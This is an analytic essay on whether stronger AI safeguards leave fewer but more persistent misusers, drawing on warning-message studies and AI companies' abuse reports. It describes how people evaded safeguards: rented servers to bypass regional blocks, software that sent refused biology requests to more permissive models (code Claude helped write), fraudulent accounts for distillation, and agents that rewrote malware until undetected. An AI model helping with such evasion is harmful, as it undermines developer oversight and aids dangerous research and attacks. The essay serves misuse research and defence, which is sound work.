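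Fear of the police may not be the main reason warnings work. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that messages offering confidential help turned away similar numbers of people in related trials. Perhaps the interruption itself gives people time to reconsider. A refusal from an AI model also interrupts people, but it may prompt them to reword the request.

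The best data on persistence come from the pornography website Pornhub. In 2021 it began warning UK users whose searches suggested an interest in abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a simple chatbot that directed them to a helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers a year of data, including 2.18 million sessions with at least one warning. The user triggered only one warning in 82 percent of those sessions.

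The more warnings a session had received, the more likely it was to receive another. According to the counts in the evaluation's appendix, 18 percent of warned sessions went on to a second warning. Of those, 29 percent went on to a third, and of those, 40 percent went on to a fourth. Among sessions that reached a tenth warning, 72 percent went on to at least one more. If the chance had stayed at 18 percent after every warning, about 14 sessions would have reached an eighth, but 3,431 did.

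A mixture of casual and determined users would produce a rise like this. With only two groups, though, the rate should level off once nearly all the casual users have gone. It kept climbing, which suggests that users' persistence varies across a wide range. The number of sessions fell by about 93 percent between the fourth warning and the eighth. With a constant 18 percent chance of continuing, it would have fallen by 99.9 percent, and with the Pareto distribution in the example above, by half. The tail was heavier than the exponential model allows, but much lighter than in the Pareto example. Both comparisons are rough because they count warnings rather than hours of work.

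Some of the rise could also come from heavier use, because people who searched more had more chances to trigger a warning, even if they were no more determined to find abuse material. A session here is the history that one browser's tracking cookie records, and it can last for weeks. Sessions with one warning contained 25 searches on average, while those with ten contained 115.

Users with a clear purpose didn't always persist. In about 37 percent of the warned sessions, the user's first action was a search that triggered the warning. About 92 percent of these sessions had no second warning, compared with 76 percent of the other warned sessions. However, these sessions were much shorter, and Scanlan and colleagues suspect that more of these users browsed privately. If so, the same person could return and appear as someone new.

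The chatbot seems to have deterred some people whom the warning alone did not. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101 percent of searches triggered it. The figure was 0.080 percent in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088 percent in July 2023, when Pornhub had switched it off for about four weeks. Other things may have changed between those years. Scanlan and colleagues also had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure its effect.

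Google's experience suggests that improving an existing warning has a smaller effect. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined a change Google made in February 2025. The old warning mostly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and offered help. The study compared about 697,000 search sessions from nine countries that got the new warning with about 372,000 from five countries that never had a warning. Relative to the trend in those five countries, the share of sessions with a repeat search fell by 3.8 percentage points, or by 5.6 points in Europe alone. A further check, which compared languages within the same country, failed because the groups' trends already differed before the change.

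More determined users may respond differently. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested new warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through the anonymity network Tor. Its users have already taken steps to hide their identities. Over 140 days, about 3.1 million of their almost 20 million searches contained banned terms and triggered a warning. When Ahmia replaced its old warning with new ones, the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7 to 15.7 percent, but the share of searches that contained banned terms didn't detectably change.

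This fits the idea that people who are easy to deter leave first. Ahmia had used blocks and warnings for years, and searches for abuse material had fallen 57.7 percent between 2017 and 2024 while total traffic doubled. Perhaps few people were left who would respond to a better warning. But the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a 25 percent fall in the odds of a banned search to a 13 percent rise. Ahmia also counts searches without linking them to people, so a few users who searched more could have hidden the departure of many others.

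Ahmia's users also show that persistence can be a poor sign of skill or commitment. In a survey of people looking for abuse material there, 45 percent were between 18 and 24. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that many are still unfamiliar with the dark web, since they are searching on a site that filters out the material they want. Many also seem to have mixed feelings about what they are doing. The rate of clicks on offers of help was far higher on Ahmia than on Google, where 0.73 percent of sessions with the new warning included such a click. But the two sites count clicks differently, and Ahmia's warning fills the page.

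The effect of a warning can also fade. Between December 2017 and June 2018, British police bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and attacks on UK targets stayed level for six months while they rose elsewhere. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. Refusals and classifiers stay in place, so their effect wouldn't end that way, but people may get used to them. On Pornhub, requests for help through the chatbot dropped most sharply after the first three months.

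AI developers could collect similar evidence from their own services. ChatGPT already shows warnings to people who look for child abuse material, according to Gaydio's *More than 70 million warnings sent to people*. OpenAI could measure what share of accounts try again after a first, second and third block, both for these requests and for requests about weapons or malware. If that share rose with each block, as it did on Pornhub, it would support the idea that the people who remain after misuse becomes harder are more persistent.

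With such a count, some people who went elsewhere would still appear to have given up. Umbach and colleagues point out that a user who gives up after seeing the warning looks the same in Google's logs as one who closes the page and opens a Tor browser. AI developers have the same problem. Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model could look for another that will help them.

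## Where blocked misusers go

A developer that counts fewer misuse attempts after hardening a model can't conclude from the count alone that people stopped. Some may have given up, but others may be sending the same requests to a different model or may have found wordings that the classifier misses.

How much harm the developer has prevented depends on the mix. Leave aside the people with better wordings, and count each attempt on the original model as one unit of harm. Let *m* be the share of the missing attempts that moved elsewhere, and *h* the harm each one does there compared with before. Then:

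Harm prevented = missing attempts × (1 − m × h)

In an example with invented numbers, attempts fall from 1,000 a month to 300, and each original attempt counts as one unit of harm. If half of the missing 700 moved to a model that makes them 80 percent as harmful, the developer has prevented 420 units of harm. The developer would see a 70 percent drop in its logs, but total harm would fall by only 42 percent. If all 700 moved to an equally useful model, total harm would not fall at all. The developer's own records don't contain the share of attempts that moved (*m*) or how harmful they were on the other model (*h*).

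Both numbers depend on where people go, and so does the chance that anyone notices them there.

| Where the person goes | Help that remains | Who can still see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model from the same developer | Less, depending on how far apart the models are | The same developer |
| Another company's model | Sometimes as much as before | The other company, if it looks |
| A downloaded model | Roughly what the best closed models offered some months earlier | Nobody, if the person runs it on their own machines |
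| Methods without AI | Whatever people, publications and ordinary software provide | No AI developer, though others may notice the results |

### A weaker model from the same company

In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic avian influenza, or bird flu. About half of confirmed human cases have been fatal, but the viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people. The research concerned how these viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. The plan included giving the virus mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also lead to a laboratory accident or help someone create a dangerous strain.

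The researcher was in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and got around the restriction by connecting through rented US servers. The account used an automatically generated username from a privacy-focused email service. Over several weeks, the researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages about the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and which experiments to do first.

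All of these exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, which block this kind of work on its stronger models. The company estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have given.

Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, and it describes no failed attempt on a stronger model, so the researcher may have just preferred cheaper models. Either way, the researcher got less help, and Anthropic could still read the conversations.

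Anthropic deliberately produces the same effect when it passes blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5. This protects the public only as long as the weaker model really is weak, but Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour.

### Another company's model

Another case, also in May 2026, began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would genetically alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic was worried enough to investigate.

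The investigation led to an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-data-retention service, which means the provider doesn't keep the customer's requests or the answers.

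The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through accounts without that protection. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. To keep these customers happy, the developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had evaded its regional blocks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists could still access Claude through companies with zero-data-retention arrangements.

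The developers then changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the new version, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

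Moving to another model now took the scientists no effort. A person's patience doesn't matter if software switches models before they see a refusal. The change also removed the kind of evidence that had started Anthropic's investigation, because the requests most likely to trigger a classifier would no longer reach Claude. Anthropic's count of blocked requests would fall, just as it would if the scientists had given up.

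The clearest evidence that people choose models for their weak safeguards comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu wanted to train its own GLM models on Claude's answers and reasoning. This method, called distillation, is common, but Anthropic treats it as abuse when a company does it covertly and on a large scale. Over ten days in June 2026, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to it in that period.

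Before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu targeted hacking skills in particular. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and tried to use Fable, which has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's older models. The safeguards made these attempts less productive, and Zhipu's employees eventually gave up on Fable. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, while Opus 4.6 mostly graded the solutions.

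Zhipu therefore moved to an older model from the same developer and to a competitor at the same time. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaks cost from $58 for one company's model to at least $14,200 for another's, so such a move may save a lot of effort. The replacement was a leading model, so Zhipu may have lost little by switching.

Other people may benefit from what Zhipu learned. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The test doesn't show how much of this skill came from other companies' models.

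Many operators use several companies' models from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who used ChatGPT to get help with phishing and malware and to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators typically plan with ChatGPT and carry out the plan with other models. That goes slightly further than OpenAI's account, since OpenAI couldn't confirm that the phishing automation went ahead.

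People sometimes combine models for reasons other than refusals. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, in which Claude played thousands of invented partners. A second company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude complied with nearly every request in the sample Anthropic checked, so refusals can't explain why the studio used several models. Still, someone who already has accounts with three companies can switch quickly after a block.

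Each company sees only its own part of such an operation. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year, OpenAI used a report by Anthropic about another operation to link the two to the same actor. OpenAI also tipped off Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier enforcement, which led Anthropic to an account writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50. Neither case shows whether the people moved because of a ban or had been using both services all along.

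### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards on downloadable (open-weight) models are easy to remove, and some of these models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

A person who switches to an open model loses a few months of progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. The average gap in their scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

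The gap between open and closed models seems to be larger in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months.

Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference.

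A six-month gap between closed and open models matters much more to some misusers than to others. Older models can already write a convincing scam email, so a scammer who moves to an open model loses almost nothing. Someone who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have must wait for open models to catch up. Stronger safeguards delay that person, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do during it.

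*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that, because of open models, it no longer matters who should have access to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic keeps from the general public. I think that goes too far, because six months is enough to repair a lot of software if the people responsible for it know what to fix.

Running a large open model also takes expensive hardware. A person can rent it, but then a hosting company has an account to investigate.

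Some people use a closed model to build tools that later work without it. Anthropic banned a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models. The ban ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform kept running. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude.

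But misusers don't always leave when they could. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs. ChatGPT refused some of their other requests, including personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Chinese open models were available, and OpenAI says it can't determine why the operators chose an American one. Perhaps they found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and thought the risk of a ban was worth taking.

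### Carrying on without AI

Fraud, hacking and propaganda are all older than language models, and most people who use AI for them could go back to working without it if blocked, though they would be slower and their work might be worse. In its 2025 report, OpenAI found that operators were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the malware developers among them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

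OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that continued after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

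It is unclear how the operators replaced ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, the campaign had 300 operators in one province and had experimented with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, so either people or another model could have finished the plan. OpenAI found matching posts online, but they had reached almost nobody. The campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user also reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

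OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead when the user came back to ChatGPT for help with the report. If the user had edited it elsewhere, it would have looked as if ChatGPT's refusal had stopped the campaign.

### Older evidence on displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades. If a city puts cameras in one car park, thieves may move to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they began with more than 200 evaluations, 102 of which had looked for displacement or for its opposite, a benefit that spreads beyond the target.

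Two reviewers independently assessed the 574 observations in those evaluations. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent and signs of a wider benefit in 27 percent. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction. The 26 percent is the share of observations in which the evidence was consistent with displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, and one evaluation could supply many observations.

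This result is encouraging, but an AI misuser can move more easily than a car thief, who has to travel and learn a new area. Extra protection in one part of a city can also benefit nearby areas because thieves don't know exactly where it ends. But a misuser can open another browser tab and find out within seconds whether another model will answer.

When a website bans an online community, the community may move to another website. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two forums on the discussion site Reddit. One supported Donald Trump, and the other served "incels", men who believe their looks doom them to rejection by women. Reddit stopped most users from posting in the first and banned the second, and both communities moved to their own websites. The paper compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after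 it.

| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,053 | 410,903 |

The number of users fell by 52 percent in one community and 87 percent in the other. Total posts changed much less, and rose by 15 percent in the incel community. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues still conclude that both moves significantly reduced posting, because they examined the change in daily activity around the time of each move instead of comparing totals.

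The people who moved had already been more active on Reddit than those who didn't. To see whether the move itself changed them, the researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites, which identified 8,651 people in the Trump community and 286 in the incel one. These people posted less after the move, so activity per person was high on the new sites mainly because the more active users had moved. Hardening is supposed to select people in the same way, leaving a smaller and more committed group. In the Trump community, posts also became more hostile, while most changes in the incel community were not statistically significant.

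A forum loses much of its appeal when half of its members stay behind, but an AI model is just as useful to someone who arrives alone. AI misusers may therefore move more readily than the forum members did. The researchers could also follow both communities because the new sites were public, whereas people who run a model at home can't be followed this way.

The trade in DDoS attacks is a closer comparison in this respect, because a customer needs only one working service. Vu and colleagues found that the effect of the FBI's seizures faded within weeks. Moving is easier for blocked AI misusers, because the police acted against many sellers at once, while a developer that hardens its own model leaves every competitor's model available. On the other hand, people who sell attacks want customers with bad intentions, while most AI companies try to keep them out.

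### Less help and less visibility

Moving to a weaker model reduces a person's uplift, but it can also take the person away from a developer who might have stopped them. Let *p* be the person's chance of causing harm with the strongest model, *q* the chance with the alternative, and *d* the chance that the first developer would have caught them in time. If nobody is watching the alternative, driving the person away reduces the risk only when:

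q < p × (1 − d)

In an invented example, *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 6 percent. If the developer would have caught 20 percent of such people, staying carries a risk of 8 percent, so the move helps. If it would have caught 50 percent, staying carries a risk of 5 percent, so the move makes things slightly worse. The two risks are equal when the developer catches 40 percent.

If blocked misusers go elsewhere, that complicates the idea that blocking and monitoring strengthen each other, because the better a developer's monitoring works, the more it loses when a dangerous person leaves. However, hardening also stops people who would never have moved, a benefit the formula leaves out.

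If a blocked misuser moves to a weaker model from the same developer, most of the problem is avoided, because *q* falls and the developer can still catch them. This is an argument for passing some blocked requests to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. If the misuser moves to another company's model, some chance of catching them remains when the companies share what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Kenya. If they use a downloaded model, there is almost no chance that an AI company will notice.

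Anthropic's three cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. The people in each case still used Claude in some way. The bird flu researcher stayed with Anthropic's weaker models, the platform's developers still used Claude to write software, and Zhipu used Opus 4.6 to grade answers. Someone who closed their account and downloaded an open model would not be in Anthropic's report.

The platform's developers and Zhipu were also skilled and well organised, which made it easy for them to change models. If people like them tend to leave first, the misusers who remain after safeguards are strengthened may be persistent but have fewer alternatives. To measure this, AI companies would have to count how many of the people they block or ban turn up at other companies, and even that count would miss anyone who had moved to a downloaded model.

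## What abuse reports show about who remains

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find on their own services. If stronger safeguards leave a more dangerous group behind, these reports should contain signs of it, because the companies can see both the accounts and the requests. Most of the reports describe individual cases. Anthropic has also scored several hundred banned accounts on a single scale, so readers can compare them.

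### Scoring 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found these accounts. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map the user's activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

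Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. About 67 percent used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for "lateral movement", which means moving from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
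| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can contribute more to the harm, and a tool that lets it act automatically |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm resulting from the model's help |

Claude itself graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. It considered how much expertise the work required, how skilled the person seemed, and whether their tools were custom or common.

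Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, which gives a substantial score to someone who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim. The score measures how much attention a case deserves rather than whether an attack will succeed, so a high score is only a rough sign that a person is dangerous.

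### Skilled users were only slightly riskier

To see whether skilled people were also the riskiest, Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the score and compared the grade with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score.

This matters for hardening because getting past strong safeguards takes skill, or at least access to someone else's. Suppose hardening left only people whose skill was one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84 percent of the original group. If skill and risk both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.28, the remaining people would be only a little riskier on average, with an expected risk higher than that of about 61 percent of the original group.

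The true relationship could be stronger. If investigators look closely at accounts whose users are either very skilled or doing obvious harm, the study would miss most unskilled users who did little harm. That would weaken the correlation among the 832 accounts even if skill and harm were closely related among all misusers. Errors in Claude's grading could weaken it too. On the other hand, a well-organised operation might sway both Claude's and the investigators' judgments, which would raise both measures and make the relationship look stronger than it is.

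Guru and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the skill grade, and the accounts stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96). Skill is only one of several factors in a part of the score worth 35 points, so removing it could not have changed the order much. The result is therefore not strong evidence that skill hardly matters.

The number of techniques a person used was no better as a guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. What people used Claude for was more informative, as the 54 who used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

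Guru and colleagues report only one operation that scored the full 100, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Its operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. Guru and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. But building such a system also takes technical skill, unless someone has published one that others can download. By September, Anthropic was reporting that public software reproduced much of the operators' system.

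### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study to 56.1 percent in the second.

Hardening could produce such a rise by driving off low-risk users. If the number of riskier accounts stayed the same, the number of low-risk accounts must have fallen by about 61 percent. The study gives no totals for the two halves, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened. But Guru and colleagues say the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, which doesn't suggest that users left in large numbers.

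The study also mostly predates the stronger safeguards that matter here, though refusal training may have already turned some people away. Anthropic had barely begun to block hacking requests with classifiers during the study. In its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had no safeguards that blocked such requests. Guru and colleagues list real-time blocking among the measures their findings helped to shape.

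Better detection could have produced the same rise even if the mix of hackers had not changed. Suppose 400 low-risk and 400 riskier hackers use Claude in each half-year. At first, Anthropic catches half of the low-risk hackers and a quarter of the riskier ones, so the riskier ones hold 100 of the 300 banned accounts, or 33 percent. If Anthropic later catches 64 percent of the riskier hackers and still half of the low-risk ones, the riskier share rises to 256 of 456, or 56 percent. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed.

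Account selection could have had a similar effect. The study included a banned account only if Anthropic knew enough about what its user had done. If investigators began documenting serious cases more thoroughly, more of those cases would qualify. But the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so the records probably didn't become much more detailed overall.

Stronger models could also have raised the scores, because up to 35 points depend on how much the model can contribute and which tool the person uses. Someone who made the same request in both halves could move from low to medium risk just because Anthropic had released a better model. This would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't show who had left, because the people who gave up would also have become more dangerous if they had stayed.

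Guru and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They found that more people with low or middling skill were using Claude during live break-ins, not only to prepare for them. Its use for finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These figures describe what people asked for, so they don't depend on how many points the score gives for a stronger model, though they still depend on whom Anthropic caught.

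Anthropic could tell some of these explanations apart with data it already has. It could publish the number of accounts at each risk level for each half-year, and rescore the later accounts as if their users had only had the earlier models. If most of the rise disappeared, stronger models would be the main cause. If it remained, and low-risk accounts had become rarer relative to all Claude users, it would be more plausible that casual misusers had left.

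### No hacking found on the most protected models

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers a later period, from December 2025 to August 2026, which includes the release of much better protected models. The hackers it describes used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and cites their safeguards as a reason.

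Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public and has classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos lacks some of those blocks, but only vetted partners can use it.

Anthropic's tests give some evidence that Fable's classifiers work. The classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although the testers didn't try to evade them. Outside researchers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test before the launch. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, but wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

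There are several other possible reasons why Anthropic found no hacking on these models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, but it was suspended from June 12 to July 1, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). By the end of August, the public had been able to use it for only about 65 days of the nine months that the threat report covers.

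The report's section on hacking describes six cases. Suppose each was equally likely to fall on any day in those nine months, and every hacker would have used Fable whenever it was available. Even with no safeguards, there would be about a 20 percent chance that none of the six used it. If only one hacker in five would have chosen Fable, the chance would be about 75 percent. Investigations also take time, which makes a recent model even less likely to appear in the report. At least one of the cases, a campaign by a lone hacktivist in the spring, took place before Fable was available.

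This calculation assumes that Anthropic's statement covers only the published cases. The statement could also mean that the company found no hacking on Fable in any of the accounts it investigated, which would be stronger evidence.

Fable cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a user sent and $50 per million that the model generated. That was double the price of the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small-time scammer might well choose a cheaper model, but a spy agency could easily pay for Fable. The price also matters little to people who use stolen credentials, as the hacktivist did.

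The absence of hacking on Mythos is weak evidence about classifiers, because ordinary misusers couldn't get an account. Some misusers did want access to Anthropic's restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

**Misuse recorded under another model.** When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent hacking requests blocked on Fable to Opus 4.8, which answered instead. A hacker could therefore start on Fable and get all the useful help from Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it would count that person as a Fable user, an Opus user or both.

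Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and people skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers may also be good at hiding. The company keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's service. That gives investigators more to search than they sometimes have with older models. But Anthropic then deletes nearly all of it, so little may remain to examine if a campaign is discovered months later.

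Some hackers may also have gone straight to less protected models, as Zhipu did when Fable blocked its attempts to copy the model's hacking skills.

If the safeguards explain the result, they seem to have kept skilled hackers away as well as casual ones. Russian spies and experienced criminals were using Claude during these months, but on models with weaker protection. If stronger safeguards leave fewer but more dangerous misusers, a few dangerous people should still have been misusing the protected model, but Anthropic found none.

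A better test would compare Fable and Opus over the same weeks. Anthropic would need to count how many accounts on each model made hacking requests that a classifier would block, how many of those tried again, and how many got through. If Fable had fewer such accounts but a larger share of them kept trying, hardening would be affecting persistence roughly as expected. Anthropic would still have to find out whether the people who kept trying were dangerous.

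### A hacktivist, a student team and a spy agency

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have long associated sophisticated operations with governments and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now argues that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI can supply skills and labour that used to require a team. Three of its cases show how far this is true.

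The hacktivist was a French speaker who worked alone and used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. This person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented weakness in website software, stole records of party members and donors, and then built a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected to a particular political movement by name.

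The student team, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The team set up AI agents that searched security products for unknown weaknesses and kept working while the team was away. One of these systems found more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month.

The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The human operators mainly stepped in to adjust the process.

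All three used AI agents to run attacks on many targets at once, and two of them found software weaknesses that nobody had reported. An investigator judging only by technical quality would have trouble telling which one belonged to a spy agency.

The more useful evidence was that one member of the espionage group spoke Russian and that the group's methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately linked part of the same campaign, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi providers, to a branch of Midnight Blizzard (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

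The student team is harder to classify. Anthropic calls the team's work espionage but doesn't name a sponsor. Some of the material the team collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and one student had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. But the team's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign spying operation.

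The cases therefore show that small groups can now run operations that resemble a government's. This is a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because the cases don't show how skilled the people were before they used Claude. The students were studying computing, and one was seeking work as a professional hacker. The hacktivist may have been an experienced programmer. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it has no comparison with what these individuals could have done without Claude.

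Another of Anthropic's cases, involving suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters, is better evidence of low skill. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data out of a company, and let it work out how. Anthropic thinks many of them didn't fully understand the systems they were breaking into. In one theft, AI agents did almost all the work of taking login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

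If Claude can make up for a lack of skill, some casual misusers may be able to do serious damage with its help. Hardening that drives them away would then prevent much more harm than the first invented example implies. That example had 990 casual misusers and ten dangerous ones, and it assumed that each casual misuser would do very little harm. The people who stay would also be less exceptional, though their persistence and aims may set them apart. Anthropic similarly writes that the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored hackers is now intent rather than sophistication.

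Human skill still matters. Anthropic points out that people choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

### Organised groups that did little harm

OpenAI's 2026 reports include many less capable misusers, such as the scammers in its February report who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. The two Chinese influence operations in its June report were better organised. One of them posted about data centres, and its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They had studied how Facebook detects fake accounts and planned to keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some.

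Their audience was tiny. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. These people were persistent and fairly careful, but they seem to have done little harm.

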